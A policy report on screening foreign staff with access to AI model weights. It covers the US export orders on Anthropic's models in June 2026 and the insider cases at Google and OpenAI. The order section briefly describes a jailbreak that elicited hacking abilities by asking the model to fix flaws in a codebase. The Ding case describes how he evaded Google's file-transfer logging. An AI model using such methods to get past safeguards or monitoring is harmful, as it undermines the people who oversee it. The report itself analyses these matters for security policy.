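# Screening non-citizen staff and overseas offices at AI developers that hold sensitive model weights

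## Who has access to model weights and what it means to screen them equally

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, employ many people who are not citizens of the company's home country, and the largest developers have offices abroad. Some of these employees can access model weights, the files that make up an AI model. Governments have long used security clearances to decide whom to trust with secrets. A clearance is a formal decision that a person may see classified information, made after an investigation into that person's life. Governments designed clearances for citizens whose past an investigator can check at home. They suit AI developers poorly because model weights are mostly unclassified commercial property and many of the developers' staff grew up abroad. A developer that wants one standard for everyone with access to its weights must decide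 for itself what counts as an equally good check on someone whose records are in another country.

### Why a stolen copy cannot be recovered

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, described them as the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone without the weights must pay for all of that again to build such a model. A thief with a copy needs only the model's architecture (the structure its designers fix before training) and computers to run it on. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

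Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and nothing it later does to its own copy affects the stolen one. The developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model over the internet, but it cannot cut off someone running a stolen copy on their own machine, where nobody monitors the use and further copies cost almost nothing. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A court can punish the person who took the file but cannot undo the leak. Screening people before they get access therefore matters more for weights than for a password, which a company can change after a theft.

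### Who can reach them

Fewer people need access to model weights than one might expect. RAND noted that most work with weights does not require full read access, because staff can use the model through an interface that resists copying. Many researchers do have to know the details of a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes and cannot be memorized.

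Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export-control compliance at AI developers, proposes a vetting scheme based on such differences. It does not describe how any particular company works.

| Access | What the person can do | Vetting that Just Security proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Move the weights, or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a judgement on criteria adapted from government clearances, and repeated checks afterwards |
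| Unreleased models | Query a model before release, or test its abilities in areas such as weapons and hacking | A review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties involving certain countries |
| Everyone else | Ordinary work with neither kind of access | A check of legal status and a search of government lists |

The people in the middle row still pose a risk, even though they cannot take the model itself. An internal model is typically more capable and less constrained than the public version, and someone who questions it can draw out information that no stored file contains. File-access logs would not capture this, so Just Security recommends logging staff prompts and the model's responses.

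The rows group people by their permissions, which may not match their seniority. A junior storage administrator may belong in the first row and a famous scientist in the second. A developer that does not know which accounts can copy the weights cannot determine whom to screen most closely, regardless of where those people were born.

### The steps of a domestic clearance

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues for applicants to American government work, describes a process of up to six steps. It mentions no minimum number of years of residence. Residence still matters in practice because investigators rely on records and acquaintances from the places where an applicant has lived.

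To get a security clearance, a person needs a federal agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, to sponsor them for a particular post. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues state in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that the person must be a US citizen, although a non-citizen can in rare cases receive a narrower permission.

The applicant then completes a detailed questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints, which officials compare with criminal records and law-enforcement databases. If the applicant moved to the United States at twenty-five, the investigator may have little means of confirming even truthful answers about earlier years. The fingerprints may also match no records if all of the applicant's dealings with the police took place abroad.

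The agency then checks records. It verifies identity and citizenship, reviews credit history, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. Building a credit history takes years of borrowing and paying bills in the country. Based on this first screening, some agencies give the applicant an interim clearance or let them begin work before the full investigation is complete.

Next, an investigator checks the applicant's questionnaire against further records and, if the post requires it, interviews the applicant, references and other contacts. Distance is less of an obstacle than it was, because investigators can interview the applicant by telephone or video. It is harder to find former neighbours and colleagues abroad who will speak frankly to an American official, and in some countries they could get into trouble just for talking to one.

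In adjudication, an official weighs what the investigator found. For a clearance, the adjudicator applies thirteen guidelines published in a government directive known as SEAD 4. Several would suit any employer, such as those on money troubles, drug use, criminal conduct and careless handling of protected information. Three others, on allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference, presuppose that the applicant is American. If a citizen has a cousin overseas, the adjudicator can weigh that one foreign tie against the citizen's life in the United States. A French engineer in San Francisco has most of her ties in France, and no one has reason to expect her to prefer the United States to her own country. Adjudicators do have some discretion, because they judge the "whole person", good and bad together, but their baseline is still a citizen's.

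The last step is continuous vetting, in which automated checks run for as long as the person holds the post, replacing a fresh investigation every five to ten years. According to Walsh and colleagues, the checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. Staff must also report certain changes and worrying behaviour, and fill in a new questionnaire every five years. But American credit files and public records will hold little about an employee who lives in Dublin. Foreign travel may deserve a question when someone rarely leaves the country, but for an employee whose parents live in Chennai, it is a family visit.

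### Why a developer cannot simply request a clearance

An AI company that tried to put its weights team through this process would fail at the first step, even for its American employees. Walsh and colleagues explain that a person needs a clearance only if the job requires access to classified information, and that an agency must sponsor them for that reason. Weights that a company trained for commercial use are ordinarily unclassified, even if their loss would be dangerous. A clearance from an earlier job helps an engineer little, because it may become inactive once she moves to work that does not require one, although her eligibility lasts for a set period.

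AI developers put together their own standard domestic checks from questionnaires, commercial background reports and their own judgement. They can use the government security clearance process as a model. This changes the problem of equal treatment somewhat, because a developer designs the check on citizens as well as the check on everyone else, and can alter either.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

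Suppose two 29-year-old engineers apply for the same job, one that gives access to raw model weights. One grew up in Ohio. The other lived in Vietnam until she was 24 and then earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh.

A developer could screen a man from Ohio and a woman who moved from Vietnam five years ago with the same form, interview, and search of American court and credit records. This is easy to defend as fair, and both may come back clean. But the search covers his whole adult life and only the last five years of hers, and the absence of earlier records looks the same on the page as good conduct. The developer therefore knows much less about her, even though it treated them identically.

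A developer could instead require the same evidence from every applicant, such as ten years of police, credit and employment records from wherever they lived. Some countries don't keep comparable records, or won't release them to a foreign company. If the records belong to a government that might want the weights, a clean record proves little, and that government may learn from the request who is about to get access. An applicant who has done nothing wrong can therefore fail the screening because of where their records are held.

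The third possibility is to compare the risk that remains after the checks. From here on, *screening equivalence* means that a check leaves no more risk than the standard domestic one, even if its steps differ. For the engineer from Vietnam, the developer might add longer interviews or speak to people who knew her in both countries. It might let her work for a time with less sensitive access while she builds a track record.

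An employee who passes screening may still have past conduct that nobody found, or may later come under pressure, for instance through relatives within reach of a foreign security service. Better records reduce the first risk but do almost nothing about the second. For that, an employer needs other measures, such as a safe way for staff to report being approached and controls that stop any one person from copying the weights alone. Citizens may also have debts or grievances, so the same controls should apply to them.

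A fair objection to this third meaning is that nobody can measure the risk. Thefts of weights are too rare to yield a rate, so a developer could declare almost any check equivalent, or use "remaining risk" as an excuse for turning foreigners away. A developer can probably best guard against both by writing down what each step of the domestic check is supposed to reveal, then naming what would reveal the same thing, or make it matter less, for a person from abroad. It should also be honest about how it closes any gap between the two checks, because if it always narrows the foreign engineer's access, it is keeping the risk level the same by giving her a different job.

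### US persons and foreign persons

US export law defines a *US person* as a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a refugee or asylee with protected status. Any other individual is a *foreign person*. This distinction matches neither place of birth nor eligibility for a security clearance. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside an American office counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

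An engineer from India who works in California on an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers, is a foreign person. When she becomes a permanent resident, she becomes a US person, but she is still an Indian citizen and her eligibility for a clearance does not change. If she later naturalises, an agency can sponsor her for a clearance, but an adjudicator may still consider her family in India under the guideline on foreign influence. Her history and relatives are the same at all three stages. A developer that screens by legal status alone may satisfy part of its export duties, but it learns nothing about her conduct.

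### How many people this concerns

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly who has access to model weights. As Just Security notes, company-level figures are not public, and the available studies count researchers in general, by birthplace, education or citizenship, which are different measures.

An often-quoted figure, published in July 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is that 70 percent of 217 top AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The most common origins were China (50 people) and India (14). CSET chose the group by combining lists of the 100 most-published researchers, the 100 most-cited and the 100 with the highest h-index (a measure that combines output and citations) for 2010 to 2021. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent had held university posts while publishing in that period.

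The think tank MacroPolo studied a younger group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin. The last edition of its study, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), found that 47 percent of these researchers worldwide were of Chinese origin, and that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of those at US institutions. MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers the 2025 conference and puts the Chinese-origin share worldwide at 57 percent.

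Of the 10,280 researchers in that study's sample, 3,514 worked in the United States, and 2,300 of those (about 65 percent) had come from elsewhere, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*. The proportion has hardly changed since 2019. For that year, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 31 percent of the researchers at US institutions had an American first degree, which leaves 69 percent without one.

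Sheehan and Zhuang also traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in that 2019 group who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies. People who stay build up an American record that an employer can check, so screening is hardest for recent arrivals and for the years before a person moved to the US.

There is less data on citizenship. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States, the pool from which developers recruit. Business Today (2026), citing a Business Insider analysis of federal labour data, reported that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 between the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Certification is an early stage in obtaining a visa, so these numbers show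 the direction of hiring better than the size of the foreign workforce.

Some staff never move to the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London and has teams in cities including Paris and Zurich. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had opened or announced offices in London, Dublin, Paris, Munich, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore, among others, and Anthropic in London, Dublin, Zurich, Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru. An office's location does not show whether anyone there can access raw weights, and a sales team may need no access. Where someone does have access, who counts as "domestic" for screening depends on the country. In London, an employee who grew up in Britain is easy to check but is a foreign person under American export law, while a colleague on transfer from California has all their records abroad.

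## The US export orders on Anthropic's models, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, applied the distinction between US persons and foreign persons to two AI models belonging to Anthropic, a San Francisco developer. For two weeks the company could not lawfully let its foreign engineers use either model without a government licence, even if they had passed a background check.

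### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had built it on a stronger model, Mythos, and added safeguards to keep users from accessing that model's hacking abilities (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic released Mythos 5 itself only to selected partners.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export or reexport the two models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays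 a Bloomberg report on the letter and the threat of criminal charges.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, so the licence requirement was not quite a ban. But it had none that evening, and it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents the shutdown as the way to ensure compliance. According to Mayer Brown, the company said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. An account with an AI service usually shows an email address and a payment card, neither of which reveals citizenship. Anthropic could have identified foreign persons among its own staff more easily, since American employers must check every new employee's right to work.

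Commerce did not publish the letter, so which employees the order covered is uncertain. Accounts of its wording differ on permanent residents (green card holders), and the wording determines whether those on a weights team could keep working. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", which in ordinary use includes permanent residents. Mayer Brown wrote of "foreign persons", the term in the export rules, which excludes them. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, described an order that allowed only US citizens access.

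On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to the passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign national employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5, a weaker model with added safeguards, stayed in place. On paper, a French engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5.

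Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", after his department evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a model would reach someone the government wants to keep it from. The passages that Axios and Semafor printed do not describe these safeguards or set a screening standard for the exempted employees. A foreign engineer qualified by working for an approved organisation, so the government in effect relied on each employer's existing checks. A power company and a federal agency may screen their foreign staff very differently.

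Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. None of the conditions Sobhan reports mentions how Anthropic vets its employees, although a later protocol could.

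### Why the government acted, and Anthropic's reply

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios reported that Amazon had raised the matter with the government and that the administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the method gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

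Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government has not published its evidence. Semafor later reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider. The worry is reasonable, since a foreign intelligence service would have obvious uses for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws.

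These reasons all concern outsiders, either customers who get around the safeguards or partners who might pass on access. The reports contain no accusations against Anthropic employees. Officials could have argued that staff are a greater danger than customers because some staff can use a model without its safeguards. That argument would support screening everyone with such access, including Americans.

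Anthropic replied that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

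Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but said it had made jailbreaks either narrow or hard to produce and monitored use closely enough to shut down an attack quickly. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. It argued that no developer could release anything if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

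Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and it chose which details of the demonstration to describe. Its claim about GPT-5.5 is more useful than its general assurances because other people can test it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

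Critics disagreed about the government's motives. Some saw the order as further punishment in a dispute that began when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn also quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. He has a point about Mythos, which the company had called too dangerous to release broadly. But the government's rule was based on nationality, although Anthropic had warned of misuse by anyone.

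### How access inside an office becomes an export

The order reached employees in California through the deemed-export rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The rule covers only technology and source code that are subject to those regulations, so it does not cover publicly available information, such as a published paper.

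There must also be a "release". Under section 734.15 of the Regulations, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing, which can include a conversation at a whiteboard.

Under section 734.13(b), the release then counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Just Security calls this the person's country of nationality, but many engineers have had more than one. If an engineer grew up in Iran, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Seattle on a temporary visa, releasing technology to him is an export to Canada.

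His Iranian nationality doesn't affect this, even if he still has family or property in Iran. The rule gives an employer a quick answer, but the answer depends on the person's papers. If his brother has the same visa but never became Canadian, different licensing rules apply to him, even though the same security service can reach the same relatives. An employer that wants to know about pressure from abroad has to ask both men.

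The employer next checks whether this technology needs a licence for that country. Each controlled item is listed by the government under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the licence requirement varies by destination. Just Security notes that exceptions let employers release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but that no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

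If the release needs a licence, the employer applies separately for each person and includes their résumé, which officials assess for diversion risk. They may approve the application on condition that the employer follows a technology control plan, a written set of safeguards. Until they decide, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work.

The 12 June letter removed the distinctions between countries. A Canadian and an Iranian at Anthropic both needed a licence, although the ordinary rule might not have required one for the Canadian. This was the largest change for employees from allied countries. It also simplified Anthropic's task in one respect, because the company no longer had to work out which nationality counted.

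Developers remained subject to the ordinary rule after the letter was withdrawn. Just Security argues that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled technology, depending on their content. An employee who tests an unreleased model on chemical weapons may elicit controlled information, and if she is a foreign person, the developer may have exported it. Unlike an aerospace company with a drawing, the developer cannot classify such an answer in advance.

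### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Wider public restrictions have often followed. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals worldwide and a product that had previously needed no licence.

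One ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The House members accepted that the section exists for such purposes. However, section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the department identifies a technology for control. The members asked whether Lutnick had met these requirements for the two models and, if not, on what basis he could skip them.

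The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence by letter when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis, but objects to using it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. A rule about named countries is a strange basis for keeping a Danish engineer in San Francisco from her work when she has no evident connection with Chinese military intelligence.

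Both grounds depend on the Regulations covering AI models. The Regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions for building a rocket engine easily fit that definition, but a general-purpose model is harder to place. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was required. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it was not meant to cover general-purpose AI models.

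Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which the department wanted to control what these two models could produce for a hacker and did not claim power over AI models in general. It also suggests that BIS could in future publish a temporary entry on its list defining the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence and could arrange their staff's access before launch.

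### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Most people use a model over the internet. It runs on the developer's machines, and they receive its answers but no part of the model itself. Lutnick's first letter treated this kind of access as a release, although BIS had long taken a different view of remote computing.

BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found these advisory opinions still posted on the BIS website. The bureau reasoned that a company that provides computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Cloud companies have built their businesses on this advice.

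Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS the power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. Mayer Brown's argument is good but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. WilmerHale still described the act as proposed in mid-November 2026. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

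Among a developer's own staff, the dispute matters more for those who only query a model than for those who handle its weights. An engineer who copies raw weights to another machine receives the file, so the old advisory opinions would not help her if the weights are controlled technology. A colleague who types questions into an unreleased model is in much the same position as a customer. On the older view, he receives nothing controlled unless an answer contains it, but on Lutnick's view he needs a licence before asking anything. The older view therefore fits the tiered vetting that Just Security proposes.

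Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes.

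It is unclear whether the suit can proceed. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed the suit, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can respond that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose it. If the court never rules on the main question, both views of remote access will remain open, and a developer that relies on the older view when planning staff access will be taking a legal risk.

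### The earlier control on weights and the November 2026 rule

The government had tried to control model weights before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created a list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published. According to JD Supra, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 15 May.

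It is unclear whether 4E091 also covered deemed exports, which would have required a developer to get licences for foreign engineers in its American offices. Hardly any employers had to resolve this, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it in the meantime. Mayer Brown notes that the 2025 rule covered weights, while the letter of June 2026 covered the models themselves and any access to them.

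The formal rescission came with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removes 4E091 from the Regulations. This was the only entry BIS had written for model weights, and BIS has not replaced it.

The new rule's provisions on remote access apply to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale regards this as a large exception to the old advice on cloud computing. BIS has thus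 begun to regulate remote access without waiting for the bill it had asked for.

Holland & Knight explain that the rule's licence requirement can also apply if a data centre's customer, from any country, uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one. But the test is always where a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent. Employing a Chinese citizen does not make an American developer a Chinese company, so the rule does not cover that employee's access to weights.

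After November, no published rule specifies when a foreign engineer needs a licence to work with a frontier model. The ordinary deemed-export rule applies only if the weights or a particular output count as controlled technology, but the department could also send another private letter. The House members asked Lutnick whether other developers had received one. The department does not publish such letters, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

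### Proposals to bar foreign staff

Administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American AI companies from access to frontier models, according to Just Security, which cites a report by the technology news site The Information. Industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in early June left the idea out. The claim rests on one outlet's reporting, and no published draft confirms it. But ten days after the order, the letter of 12 June put much the same restriction on one company, Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* is about the alarm this caused at other developers.

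The administration was inconsistent. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had offered AI companies help vetting their personnel, but vetting has little purpose if the government means to exclude everyone who is not American.

A ban has some appeal for security officials because employers can apply it using documents they already hold, and it removes many of the people whom a foreign government could threaten through relatives at home. But it would do nothing about American insiders, and it would exclude people from allied countries and a large share of the people who build the models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* observed that a general rule of this kind could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them at every major company.

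Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most such researchers had stayed, but their finding predates the order, so it cannot show whether he is right. If a ban drove out enough researchers, they could take abroad some of the expertise it was meant to protect, including knowledge of training methods, which export licensing cannot recover.

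Overseas offices would face the same problem more severely, since most of their staff are foreign persons and an order from Washington could stop their work in an evening. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* concluded that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees without distinguishing between those in California and those abroad, so an engineer in Zurich could return to Mythos 5 on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

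## Two insider cases, at Google and OpenAI

The June 2026 export order kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from their work but contained no allegation of wrongdoing against any of them. Two criminal cases in San Francisco give some evidence of what insiders at AI companies do and when an employer could have noticed. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, of stealing trade secrets about the computers Google uses to train its AI. In October federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and much of the information about him is still allegation. Prosecutors have not accused either man of taking model weights.

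### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to reporting by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, relayed in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in Google's AI data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about how those data centres worked.

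The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates Ding's first upload to 21 May 2022, three years after he started work, and his last to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say his method helped him evade immediate detection.

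Sources give different figures for how much he took. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files, Mint reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 at trial, and the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A rival could use such documents to build better computing infrastructure for training models, but it would still have to train the models itself.

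Google's employment contract barred staff from outside work that competed with its business. About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that wanted to speed up machine learning on graphics chips. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding flew to China at the end of October 2022, stayed until late March and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was running it. He did not tell Google about either company. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers, and a document that Ding sent to its chat group said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

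Google caught him after a later, smaller upload, which he made to another personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December.

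Around 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing the month before. Google then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity, which revealed the year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days when Ding was in China. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

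Google could probably have found the earlier uploads on 8 December, three weeks sooner than it did, since it logged employees' file transfers. The delay gave Ding time to download the stolen files to his own computer. The Department of Justice states that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after his interview with the investigator. A company that catches someone moving files has good reason to search the person's whole history before accepting an explanation.

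The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In a passage that Mint quotes, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Those dates were a problem for the prosecution. The indictment describes a presentation in which Ding cited Chinese AI policy, and his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but these date from November and December 2023, more than six months after the main uploads ended.

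On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison for the thefts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

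### What Google could have known, and when

A background check in early 2019 could not have found any of this, because Rongshu did not make its offer until 2022 and Zhisuan did not yet exist. Ding had lived in the United States for about nine years, so an investigator could have called American employers and searched American records. His years in China before 2010, when he was in his early twenties or younger, were hard to check, but even complete records of them would not have shown the later offer.

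Ding gave many warning signs while he worked at Google. He uploaded documents to a private account for almost a year, spent five months in China and held a senior post at another company. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China. It also had an alert for when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. He risked creating that mismatch whenever he connected from China on a day when his colleague scanned Ding's badge.

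Ding's outside jobs were the easiest warning sign to ask about. A yearly form on other employment and business interests would have required him to disclose Rongshu or lie in writing. He was evidently willing to lie in writing, so the form would have helped only if someone checked his answers against other information, such as company registers or publicity for investor events. Google learned of the Beijing pitch about a month after it took place, which suggests his business activities were not especially hard to discover.

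### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the device was hidden in toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and it had been in place for about two days. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. He had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 but had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

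OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the person responsible and trace the device's origins, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, a Reuters report. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan returned to check the recorder on 5 October. The same day, security staff found his bag elsewhere in the building, containing his wallet, documents and a second, similar recorder, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, which cites the BBC. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

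OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement was early and did not cover conversations. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, which would interest a competitor or a foreign state even without any files.

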